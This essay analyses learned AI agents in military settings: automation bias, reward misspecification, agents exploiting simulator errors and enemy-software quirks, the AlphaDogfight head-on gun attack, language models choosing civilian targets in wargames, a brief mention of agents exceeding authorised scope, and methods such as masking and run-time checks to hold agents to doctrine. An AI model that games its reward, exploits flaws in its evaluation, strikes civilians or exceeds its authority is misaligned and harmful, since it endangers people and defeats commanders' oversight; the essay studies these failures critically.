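If soldiers trust an agent too much in towns and too little in open ground, having it explain its recommendations can improve their calibration, but only if the explanations help them accept good recommendations more often than bad ones. Explanations that are equally persuasive for both only make soldiers accept more recommendations, whether good or bad.

The scout vehicle example shows the difference. Suppose the soldier accepts half of the agent's labels, regardless of the setting or whether they are right. She will be right 85% of the time in open ground and 70% of the time in towns, or 77.5% on average. Now suppose the designers add a fluent explanation to every label, and she accepts 70% of labels in both settings. Her accuracy rises to 87% in open ground but falls to 66% in towns, so her average drops to 76.5%, even though a survey would show that she trusts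 the agent more. Suppose the designers instead add a warning when a picture is unlike the training set, and she accepts 90% of labels in open ground and 20% in towns. Her average then rises to 82.5%.

There is little evidence from military settings. In a short review of the wider research, Kahn and colleagues report that the designs that best reduce automation bias get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The researchers' own experiment did not test explanations.

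A further problem with language-model agents is that the same model produces both the recommendation and the explanation for it. A soldier who finds the explanation convincing has therefore not gained independent evidence that the recommendation is right. She would do better with evidence she can check, such as the image of a reported vehicle, when it was taken and which other sensors detected the vehicle.

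Designers can also have soldiers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Both aircraft experiments did this, which may partly explain why people changed so few of their answers. Many real tools show the recommendation first, and automation bias with those tools could be considerably higher than 3.9% or 9%. However, a crew with a missile approaching may not have time to record a judgement first.

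## Why do learned tactics depart from written doctrine, and when is that a fault?

At the bridge, the drones went west because of their training, although under the manual they should have been east of the road. Doctrinal alignment is how closely an agent's behaviour fits the doctrine, rules of engagement and intent that bind the human force around it. Nothing in the drones had broken, but they were badly aligned because nobody had built the manual into their reward or simulator.

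Departing from doctrine is sometimes the right choice. Officers sometimes win by ignoring the manual, and an agent may find a tactic that its writers overlooked. But the agent may instead have learned to exploit a gap in its training. The two can look the same to an observer, so it helps to know where departures come from.

Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the German armed forces, train agents to command companies in simulated battalion-level battles. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, they write that trained units may ignore tactics, techniques and procedures or rules of engagement because the reward is badly defined, the agent has explored too little, or its training data are too few or biased. They did not measure how much each cause contributes. Two causes they do not list are errors in the simulator and situations unlike anything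 in training.

### What the reward leaves out

Möbius and colleagues point out that units rewarded only for destroying the enemy may put that ahead of taking the objective or avoiding casualties. Suppose the designers avoid this mistake by scoring all three. An agent commanding a tank company earns 1 point for each enemy vehicle it destroys and 3 points for taking the objective, and loses *w* points for each vehicle it loses. It has two plans, and both take the objective. The flanking attack destroys four enemy vehicles and loses two, which earns 4 + 3 − 2*w* = 7 − 2*w*. The frontal assault destroys nine and loses eight, which earns 9 + 3 − 8*w* = 12 − 8*w*.

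| Penalty per own loss (*w*) | Flanking attack | Frontal assault | Plan the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 12 | Frontal |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | Frontal |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 | Frontal |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Flanking |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | Flanking |

The frontal assault scores higher until *w*, the penalty for each friendly vehicle lost, exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. Officers learn as a principle to avoid attacking a strong enemy head-on if there is a way round, but here the choice depends only on *w*. The designer may not notice whether her penalty is above or below the threshold. A penalty of 0.8 looks careful because it makes each friendly vehicle worth nearly as much as an enemy one, but it produces a company that loses eight vehicles when it could have lost two.

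No fixed value of *w* would reproduce the principle either, because an officer might accept the assault if the enemy were about to blow up the bridge, but refuse it if the company had to fight again that afternoon. Other concerns may have no term in the reward. If the reward leaves out the bridge, a plan that shells it is not penalized. Doctrine leaves a lot unsaid too, but its readers already know that they will need ammunition tomorrow and that the mortar crew behind them is on their side.

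Designers can add more terms to the reward, but this creates other problems. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that reward shaping, in which experts give the agent extra points along the way for behaviour they consider good, often encourages behaviour nobody intended. A fighter agent that earns points for every second behind an enemy aircraft, for example, might learn to follow it without shooting. They also say that shaping limits the agent's ability to find the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the answer.

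The difficulty grows with the size of the task. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND study of operational-level command, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) found published solutions to many individual problems in reinforcement learning, including how to define the training precisely. They found none that solved all the problems a broad military application would probably face.

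### Errors the agent can exploit

Every simulator has errors, and training tends to favour tactics that exploit the ones that help the agent. Suppose a flanking tactic is worth 10 points both in the simulator and in the field, while a rush across open ground is worth 6 in the field but 12 in the simulator, because the simulated enemy reacts too slowly. Training will select the rush. A longer search can make this worse, since an algorithm that tries thousands of tactics is likely to find those the simulator overrates most.

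Fighter aircraft provide a real example of such a gap. DARPA and the US Air Force have flown learned agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added structural limits before the agents flew in combat tests. Without them, nothing kept an agent from making turns that would damage a real F-16, and some of its simulated wins may have depended on such turns.

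Doctrine has an advantage here because many of its warnings come from real aircraft that broke. An agent gets that knowledge only if somebody puts it into the simulator. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until an agent actually flies.

### Gaps in what the agent has practised

An agent may also ignore a doctrinal tactic because it rarely or never tried it in training. Suppose a flanking attack takes three correct decisions in a row, and the agent earns no reward unless it makes all three. If an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of making each decision correctly, it will complete the attack about once in a thousand runs. It will discover the frontal assault almost immediately, and training may settle on that before the flanking attack has succeeded often enough to affect the policy.

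Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, reports that AI systems playing games often settle for a poorer strategy when it is easier to discover. For example, agents playing the war game StarCraft II and the team battle game Dota 2 seemed to rely on their skill in small fights, which may have weakened their long-term planning.

The available actions limit exploration too. In the simulation by Möbius and colleagues, the agent writes its orders with a vocabulary of 22 words, digits and punctuation marks. It can tell companies to attack, move or observe, and call on artillery, attack helicopters or aircraft. The researchers kept the list short because a larger one slowed training badly. The vocabulary has no word for smoke, so this agent could never learn to cross open ground behind a smokescreen.

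Agents that learn from records of human behaviour depart from written doctrine when those records are biased. If the records come from exercises in which helicopters were always available, the agent will learn plans that need helicopters. Language models may have a similar bias, since people presumably write much more about crises that led to war than about those that ended without one.

An agent with a high average score can still do badly in unfamiliar situations. Scharre writes that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against people online. But when the company let an audience choose a poor set of characters for them, the agents kept using familiar tactics that no longer suited the team, and played badly. Each time the game's developer added new characters or maps, researchers had to alter the model by hand. Human poker players also found situations that the agent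 Libratus had not worked out, and its developers ran extra calculations overnight to fill those gaps. An enemy in war will look for such situations, as the jammers did at the bridge.

### The head-on gun attack

The best-known learned tactic in military aviation comes from AlphaDogfight, a contest that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution programme. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulator for fights between two F-16s, and eight teams entered agents. In the final, in August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the service's course for weapons instructors, and won all five fights. (Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, record 5–0.)

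The agent won most of these fights at the merge, the moment when two aircraft meet and pass. It flew at Banger nose to nose and hit him with the gun on the way in, which nobody had programmed it to do. Banger used tactics like those that F-16 pilots learn. He survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight.

Human pilots do not practise this shot, because training rules forbid it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) requires attackers to stop any gun attack inside 9,000 feet if they are more than 135 degrees from the target's tail (180 degrees is head-on). Aircraft must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, and two that approach head-on must each turn right unless that would make their paths cross. Two jets approaching head-on at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second. They cover the last 9,000 feet in under seven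 seconds and the last 500 in less than four-tenths of a second, which is too little time for a pilot who is still aiming to turn away.

Several of the causes above contributed to the tactic. The contest gave the agent perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic. According to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, the agent had to keep its opponent within a one-degree cone, and it won many fights against Lockheed Martin's agent because its opponent's nose was a degree off. At a range of 3,000 feet, one degree spans about 52 feet, slightly more than the length of an F-16. With a real sensor, an error of one aircraft length in the target's position could have spoiled the shot.

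The reward also affected the agent's tactics. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, said the agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and would attack on a 51% chance of a kill. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a kill and loses *L* points for losing its own aircraft, and each pass ends in one or the other. If *p* is the chance of a kill, the expected score from attacking is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1, the agent attacks on any chance above 50%, which fits Bell's description. With *L* = 4, it attacks only when the chance is above 80%. A pilot who accepted 51% each time would have about a 3.5% chance of surviving five passes. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more cautious.

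However, the agent didn't break combat doctrine. The 9,000-foot rule protects pilots in training, and according to Sandboxx News, no such limit applies in a real dogfight. But pilots fight much as they train, so a rule written to prevent collisions in peacetime can keep them from developing a shot that might work in war. The contest showed how the rule can limit pilots in this way, even if this particular shot proves useless outside the simulator.

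### Safety rules on the X-62A

The agents that flew in the X-62A had to follow the training rules. Starting in late 2022, they made 21 flights without dogfighting, and in September 2023 an agent fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The team wrote safety algorithms for the agent. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. The agent flew defensively before it was allowed to attack, and often came within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could switch it off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

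Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's claim that the agent never broke the training rules. The tests included head-to-head fights. If the 9,000-foot rule applied to them, the agent must have given up the shot that won the 2020 contest, because an aircraft's gun has a range much shorter than 9,000 feet. We can't tell how much this hurt the agent's performance, because the results are classified and the programme's manager declined to give them to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Fortune later reported that some versions of the agent were already beating human pilots in the air, but it gave no scores or conditions.

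Tests in 2026 were a step away from perfect information, another weakness of the original contest. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent in the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. This is the manufacturer's own count, and the company doesn't say how many attempts failed. Moving into position for an intercept also takes much less precision than a head-on gun attack.

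The Air Force's test pilot school flew a parallel series in April. It included an agent from an outside company and improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users (EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, 2026). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. The programme has moved from a contest without the training rules to aircraft with explicit limits. Public evidence shows that agents can fly within those limits, but not whether they still fight better than people when they do so.

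### Language models in wargames

Language models learn much of what they know about war from human writing, so they might behave more like officers than an agent that has only fought copies of itself would. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked language models to respond in the teams' place. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the players were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

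Agreement with experts is a limited standard, since experts can be wrong about a crisis that has never happened. But the last result is a bad sign for using simulated staff officers to challenge a plan. Officers disagree partly because their temperaments and experience differ, and these simulated players did not reproduce that.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used a measure closer to a legal standard. In each simulation, one language model ran all six fictional nations in an air conflict. Each nation chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included attacks on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran each of three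 models 30 times, with the conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. He gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, the average toll of three similar attacks in the past ten years.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
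| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region, although for the number of civilian strikes only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. The models barely differed in how often they chose dual-use strikes, which can be lawful, depending on proportionality and precautions. Expected harm per strike rose for all three models as the conflict went on.

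These strikes were a small share of all actions. Six nations each choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target less than 1.4% of the time. But the strikes were clustered. Gemini's average of 0.90 per simulation means 27 strikes in 30 simulations, and all of them happened in five simulations. LLaMA's roughly 104 strikes happened in 20. For both models, simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average. One possible reason is that six copies of the same model were reacting to one another's attacks. A test that stopped after a few turns could miss many of these strikes, because a model that behaves lawfully at the start of a conflict may not do so once the other side has escalated.

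Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use will behave, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. No officers played the game, so it can't show whether people would have done better. The game's menu also included a strike on a refugee camp, which a real planning tool shouldn't offer. But the menu made the legal question unusually easy, since the models didn't have to work out from a blurry image whether a building was a hospital. Outside wargames, general-purpose agents exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026.

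### What doctrine is worth

People who want agents to keep to doctrine value it first because it makes units predictable to one another. Some of its rules are pure conventions. Two aircraft that meet head-on pass safely if each turns right, and would pass just as safely if each turned left. An agent that trains against copies of itself might well learn to turn left and never collide. When it meets a human pilot who turns right, both aircraft will move to the same side. Scharre, who is enthusiastic about novel machine tactics, makes the general point that agents trained only through self-play will play differently from people and may need special training to cooperate with them.

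Under the Air Force's training rules, a defending pilot who has lost sight of the attacker and no longer knows what is going on must manoeuvre predictably, so that the attacker can avoid her. An agent rewarded for being hard to hit would probably manoeuvre unpredictably.

When an agent breaks a convention, the harm often falls on people whose losses aren't included in its reward. Suppose the drones at the bridge destroy one more enemy mortar crew by flying west, and the battalion has to stop firing its own mortars for ten minutes to avoid hitting the drones. The drones' score rises even though the platoon in the water has no covering fire during that time.

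Doctrine also records lessons, many from events too rare for one officer to have seen, and turns the law into steps that tired people can follow. A targeting procedure that requires a second check of a building makes staff less likely to forget the duty to take precautions. An agent that skips the check to save time may score higher in every simulation where the building is empty.

Each of these arguments has limits. The enemy can read doctrine too, so a unit that is predictable to its friends may also be predictable to its opponents. Lessons also go out of date. Pfaff, of the Army War College, argues that prescriptive rules and sequential staff work make a force good at acting but less good at revising its understanding of a changing environment. As the head-on shot suggests, a rule can also limit how people fight even though it was written for another purpose. The argument from law is much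 stronger, because the duty to spare civilians does not depend on whether sparing them helps to win.

### What novelty is worth

Scharre uses examples from games to argue the opposite. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. The chess program AlphaZero led grandmasters to explore new openings. Across several games, agents used a wider range of tactics than people, coordinated their attacks better and made fewer careless errors. Scharre concludes that militaries should spend more on experiments and wargames to learn what such agents can do.

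The games show that human experts can overlook good tactics even after centuries of study, but they are weaker evidence that a strange tactic will work in war. A Go program plays millions of games under the exact rules of the match, and each game has a clear winner, but a military agent trains under rules that only approximate real combat, for a goal that somebody had to translate into points. Scharre himself warns that agents which struggle with small rule changes could fail fatally in combat.

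Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, extend the argument from tactics to campaign plans. They begin with Ulysses Grant, who left his supply lines in 1863 to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried it out, and it worked. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look just as wrong to commanders. They think more creative plans will be harder to understand, so commanders who insist on an explanation risk losing to an enemy who doesn't.

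Vicksburg is famous because Grant won, so it can't show on its own that commanders should accept baffling plans. One would also have to count the generals who cut their supply lines and lost. Sherman had good reasons to accept Grant's plan. He had served under Grant in earlier battles and could argue with him about it. Grant shared his army's purpose and would have suffered from its defeat. A commander who receives a strange plan from software can judge it only by the software's record, and software will have almost no record of planning campaigns.

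As a substitute for explanation, Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. If the systems agreed, the plan would go to the commander, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations agree. Humans would investigate any disagreement.

This works only to the extent that the systems' errors are independent. Suppose each of three systems is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand cases. But if they trained in similar simulators and share a flaw that misleads all three in 8% of cases, they will be wrong together at least 80 times in a thousand, and the commander will see agreement. The method also works against the kind of plan it is meant to rescue. If only one of the three systems finds the equivalent of Grant's march, the systems disagree, and the plan goes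 to human reviewers who by assumption can't understand it.

Bunch and colleagues are more cautious and recommend starting with narrow applications. They expect that distrust may limit reinforcement learning to processes people already perform, since people can't reasonably evaluate larger ones. A force that followed this advice would miss some brilliant plans, but an experienced officer could still judge whether the surprising plans it did get were any good.

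### Telling an innovation from a defect

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular tactic than in general, and the answer depends first on what kind of rule the agent has departed from. A departure from the law or the rules of engagement is a fault however well the tactic works. So is a tactic that defeats the commander's intent, such as one that wins the fight by destroying a bridge the commander wanted intact. If the rule is a convention, the departure is a fault until everyone who relies on the convention knows about the change and can adjust to it. If the rule records a lesson about what works, the agent may be right and the manual wrong, so the tactic has to be judged on the evidence.

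The evidence should show where the advantage comes from. Engineers can change the parts of the simulator they trust least, such as by adding sensor errors or making the enemy react faster, and see whether the tactic still wins. A tactic that depends on one doubtful assumption is probably exploiting it. Engineers can also vary the reward. In the tank example, the frontal assault wins at *w* = 0.8 and loses at 0.9, and no commander could say which is the true value of a vehicle and its crew. A tactic that is better at every plausible value of *w* deserves more attention than one that is better only in a narrow range.

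An innovation should also work against an opponent who has seen it before. Banger lasted longer in his fifth fight than in the first four, which suggests that people can learn to delay the head-on shot, if not to beat it. Finally, it helps if somebody can describe the tactic in a sentence and teach it, because then the people nearby can plan around it and the force can write it into doctrine. Go players described and taught some of AlphaGo's moves even though nobody could follow the program's calculations. Tactics that nobody can describe may still be good, but they are safer where no friendly unit depends on knowing what the agent will do.

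By these standards, the head-on gun attack is a fault in a training exercise, where it breaks a rule that keeps pilots alive. That rule does not apply in war, and the attack might suit an uncrewed aircraft fighting well away from friendly ones, since a commander could reasonably accept a higher risk of losing a machine than of losing a pilot. If the aircraft were flying with a human wingman, the attack would be a fault until the wingman knew to expect it. There is still no public evidence on whether the attack works with real sensors.

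## How can doctrine be built into a learned agent?

Engineers can build doctrine into a learned agent by adding terms to the reward, giving the agent its objective as an input, starting its training from doctrinal examples, removing forbidden actions from its choices, or having a separate program check each decision before it takes effect. If the agent is a language model, they can also give it the text of the doctrine manual. Only this last method uses doctrine as officers write it. For the others, someone must first turn the text into numbers, examples or conditions, and much of the doctrine is lost in the process.

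### One principle, three encodings

Armies commonly teach that a commander should keep a reserve, which means holding some troops out of the fight to exploit a success or deal with a surprise. An agent trained in a simulator may never learn to do this if the simulated enemy rarely does anything surprising, because holding troops back would then seem wasteful.

Suppose an agent commands four companies and a victory is worth 20 points. In the simulator it wins 80% of battles if it commits all four companies at the start, 75% if it holds one back until the critical moment, and 50% if it never commits that company. A designer who wants the agent to keep a reserve adds a bonus of half a point for every turn that one company stays out of the fight. The critical moment comes after seven turns in a ten-turn battle and after 30 turns in a 60-turn battle.

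| Plan | No bonus | Bonus, 10 turns | Bonus, 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything at the start | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Commit the reserve at the critical moment | 15 | 18.5 | 30 |
| Never commit the reserve | 10 | 15 | 40 |

The agent learns to keep a reserve only when it receives a bonus for doing so. With the bonus, it behaves like a textbook commander in the short battle, but in the long one it leaves a quarter of its force idle and loses half the time. The designer could cap the bonus, but the doctrine manual doesn't specify a limit.

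Masking gives a firmer guarantee. Before the agent chooses, software sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If the policy gives 50% to attacking with the front companies, 30% to waiting and 20% to committing the last company, masking the third action raises the first two to 62.5% and 37.5%. The agent will then always have a reserve, but it will be unable to use it even at the moment for which the commander kept it. The agent may also satisfy the mask by holding back a company with only two working tanks.

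A run-time rule can be more flexible. A separate program reads each order before it goes out and applies a condition such as "if this order leaves no uncommitted company above 70% strength, and the commander has not released the reserve, hold the order and ask her." This is closer to how a human staff would handle the decision. But the programmer chooses the 70% threshold, and the rule needs a definition of "uncommitted" that covers a company already driving towards the front. Asking the commander also requires a working radio, and somebody has to decide in advance what the agent does with the company when she can't answer.

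Better programming would remove some of these faults, but the main difficulty is in the principle itself. It does not specify how large the reserve should be or how long to hold it, and applying it well depends mostly on judging when the critical moment has come. It also conflicts with the principle that a commander should concentrate force at the decisive point, which is an argument for committing everything. Officers settle such conflicts case by case, but software needs a rule, and whoever writes that rule makes a decision that doctrine had left to the commander.

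Other parts of doctrine are much easier to encode. Airspace boundaries and minimum distances between aircraft are already expressed in numbers, which is one reason the X-62A's engineers could write safety algorithms for its agents.

### Adding the order to the reward

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) points out that rewarding an agent for destroying the enemy and preserving its own side can teach it to avoid fighting altogether. If the agent gains a point for each enemy vehicle destroyed and loses a point for each of its own, an attack that destroys three and loses four scores −1, while staying put scores 0.

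Park and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained an agent to command a cavalry task force against a mechanised infantry battalion. To get it to advance, they penalised units for being away from the objective locations in the operation order. They penalised units with no assigned location for moving. After 9 million simulation steps the agent had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, but its ground forces still weren't reaching their objectives. By 126 million steps it was calling for artillery fire and moving its tanks towards the objectives.

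The penalty encodes where the order sends the units, but not why. Park and colleagues also used doctrine to set up the scenario. They made the attackers stronger, with the old rule in mind that an attacker needs an advantage of about three to one. This made the scenario realistic, but it meant the agent never had to decide whether to attack without that advantage.

They also used a mask, which stopped a unit from firing until it had detected its target well enough. This can prevent blind firing, but it can't distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

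### Telling the agent what matters

A fixed reward gives an agent fixed priorities. Möbius and colleagues wanted an operator to be able to change them during a battle without retraining the agent. Their system works as follows:

1. Two sides of up to ten companies each, usually eight combat and two reconnaissance, fight over a target area on a map that can reproduce real terrain. The attacker must take the area, and the defender must hold it until the game ends.
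2. Each turn, the agent receives an image of the terrain, tables of friendly forces, enemy forces and available support, its own previous order, and the operator's current objective in words.
3. The agent writes its orders with the 22-token vocabulary. An order can run to about 40 tokens, so that it can direct several companies at once.
4. Before each word, a mask removes the words that cannot come next. The name of a unit must have a number after it, for example, and the agent cannot give orders to a company that the enemy has already destroyed.
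5. A program reads the finished order and passes it to hand-written rules, which move the company or make it attack.
6. The reward depends on the objective in force. Early in training the objective stays the same, and extra rewards help the agent to write meaningful orders. Later, the software draws several objectives at random and weights their rewards.

The policy chooses an action based on an observation *s* and an objective *g*, and training maximises the reward for whichever *g* the agent received. To the agent, which doesn't understand English, "as few own losses as possible" is an input that was paired with a particular reward during training, so an operator can only usefully give it the kinds of objectives it was trained on. Möbius and colleagues stress that engineers cannot add the ability to follow objectives to a finished agent without changing the model.

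Training took seven days and a billion simulation steps on one server with two graphics cards. The trained policy moved its companies differently depending on whether the operator asked for a fast attack or few losses. Möbius and colleagues say the cautious setting was usually the better strategy.

They also compared an agent trained with one priority to an agent trained with three. The agent with three priorities learned more slowly at first but later won more often. They think the changing objectives made it try more tactics, which is plausible and would help with the exploration problem that keeps agents from finding doctrinal tactics. But the paper shows one curve for each agent and reports no repeated runs, and agents trained with identical settings can turn out very differently.

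Although the paper's title mentions military doctrines, the experiment tested priorities such as speed and low losses. Möbius and colleagues did not measure how often the agent complied with a passage of doctrine. Their masks exclude orders that are impossible but not orders that are forbidden. The agent also did not learn how a company should carry out an attack. Programmers had written that part with expert advice, so any sound tactics the companies used while carrying out an attack came from the programmers.

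This division of labour could still be useful. A force could write its established drills by hand and let the agent learn only when to order each one. The agent couldn't alter a drill, though it could order one at the wrong time.

An objective of this kind also conveys much less than a commander's intent. A subordinate told only "few losses" would know which outcomes the commander prefers but could not work out what to do at a flooded ford. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues conclude in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that machines can meet several principles of mission command in some contexts and not in others.

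### Starting from a doctrinal manoeuvre

Engineers can also train an agent on examples of what an experienced officer did in various situations, adjusting the policy until it makes the same decisions. This method needs no reward and captures habits that nobody has written down. However, small errors accumulate. An agent that matches the officer in 98% of decisions has only a 36% chance of matching him in 50 decisions in a row, and after its first mistake it may be in a situation that the examples don't cover.

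A common remedy is to start with doctrine and then let reinforcement learning take over. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this at the Army Research Laboratory in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, using a scripted manoeuvre instead of recorded examples. Two sides of eight marines each fought on a modified StarCraft II map with two hills. The doctrine was the single envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another goes round to attack from the side or rear.

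The learning agents earned 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, with no penalty for their own losses. Some started with the marines already in two teams at the positions the manoeuvre requires. Others followed a scripted march to the points of attack before learning took over. An agent without doctrine started with all the marines in one place. The researchers trained ten models of each kind for a million steps.

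| Agent | Enemy responds to | Battles won | Own losses (of 8) | Enemy losses (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | One team at a time | 70% | 2.37 | 5.62 |
| Doctrinal start, then learning | One team at a time | 91% | 2.12 | 7.41 |
| Doctrinal march, then learning | One team at a time | 93% | 2.80 | 7.89 |
| Doctrinal start, then learning | Both teams | 100% | 1.76 | 8.00 |

Two other agents did not learn. They followed a script, making the doctrinal march and then shooting at the nearest enemy. The one with unlimited sight and weapon range won every battle, but the one with the same short range as the learning agents did worse than all of them.

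The learning-only agent's low losses are misleading because three of its ten models had learned to do almost nothing, so they lost few marines but also rarely won. If those three lost no marines, the other seven lost an average of about 3.4, more than any of the hybrids.

Basak and colleagues conclude that doctrine guided the agents to better behaviour. The figures support this, but less firmly than the averages suggest. Against an enemy that responded to one team at a time, four of 20 hybrid models failed to reach a 100% win rate, compared with three of ten learning-only models. Chance could easily produce that difference. The other ten hybrid models all reached 100% against an enemy that responded to both teams (last row), but nobody tested a learning-only agent against that enemy, so there is no fair comparison. Doctrine did not speed up learning either, since the learning-only models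 that reached 100% did so sooner than the successful hybrids.

The tactics are more informative than the scores. The best learning-only model exploited the order in which the enemy software chose whom to chase. Its marines advanced, turned back and split up, and the enemy ran after those in the rear while the others shot at it. This would be useless against an enemy with a different program. The hybrids that began at doctrinal positions usually learned to lure the enemy past a hill, where the second team was waiting. This is recognisably a military tactic, but the researchers had taken envelopment from the manual, and the agents learned an ambush. Once reward guided their behaviour, nothing held the agents to the doctrine they had started from. Only the scripted march ensured that the marines went round the enemy, and the models that used it lost the most marines of the three hybrids.

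### Rules that software can check

Neither rewards nor examples can guarantee that an agent will hold back, because a large enough gain elsewhere may outweigh a penalty. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to reinforcement learning in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*. They propose instead to write the mission in a form that software can check before launch, an approach they developed at the Naval Postgraduate School and two Raytheon companies.

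In one approach, a vehicle's mission is a graph of goals, such as searching an area or taking a sample. Each goal has three exits. The vehicle takes the "succeed" exit when it has finished, and the "fail" exit when something has gone irrecoverably wrong. It takes the "constraint" exit when it recognises that carrying on would break a rule. This exit often leads to a different goal, and it can require the vehicle to consult a commander before using lethal force.

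The mission is then encoded in an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them. One relation records that a vehicle can carry out a certain goal, and another that it can identify a coming breach of a certain constraint. From these relations, a reasoning program can prove that the vehicles are capable of the mission, that no path through the graph ends in a breach of a constraint, and that at least some paths might succeed.

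One constraint for the drones at the bridge would be to stay east of the road. A drone with accurate position data can detect when it is about to cross, so the program could prove that the drone will always turn back whenever it detects this. If jamming corrupted the position data, the proof would still be correct, but the drone could cross without detecting it and end up over the village.

The rule against firing into the village unless fire comes from it is harder because the drone must identify where fire is coming from. The mission's author can state in one line that it can do this, whether or not that is true. A drone that recognises 95% of imminent breaches will miss one in 20, despite the proof. Brutzman and colleagues openly assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough, and they leave the signs of an imminent breach outside the model. They also assume that the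 mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, which the reserve example showed to be the hardest part of doctrine.

The method could work with a learned agent if the policy flew the vehicle during each goal and a hand-written graph determined when to leave that goal. The proof would then cover the graph but not the policy's flying. Brutzman and colleagues built on decades of work, including sea trials with underwater robots, but they report no test with a learned policy.

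### Giving a language model the manual

A language model can use doctrine as written, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the manuals into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the text given to the model. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) explains that this matters to the military because general-purpose models sometimes invent plausible facts, which is unacceptable when a decision must comply with particular rules of engagement. The paper extends retrieval to diagrams and maps by having software describe them in words.

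Retrieval makes it more likely that the right rule is in the model's context, but the model may still misread or ignore it. Retrieval can also miss an exception in another chapter. A search for where the drones may fly could return the passage that restricts them to the east side of the road, but not the one that lets them cross when the mortars have stopped firing.

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a retrieval tool that works offline. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated the answers it produced using three different language models. These ratings measure how good pilots find the answers, but they don't show that an agent acting on those answers would follow doctrine.

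Developers can instead train a model on doctrine. *SALUTE* (2026), a project to test and adapt language models for defence, generates questions from doctrinal texts. One of the four question categories covers how judgement depends on conditions, limits and exceptions. But every question must be answerable from its source passage, so even this category tests whether a model can explain an exception, not whether it would notice one during an operation.

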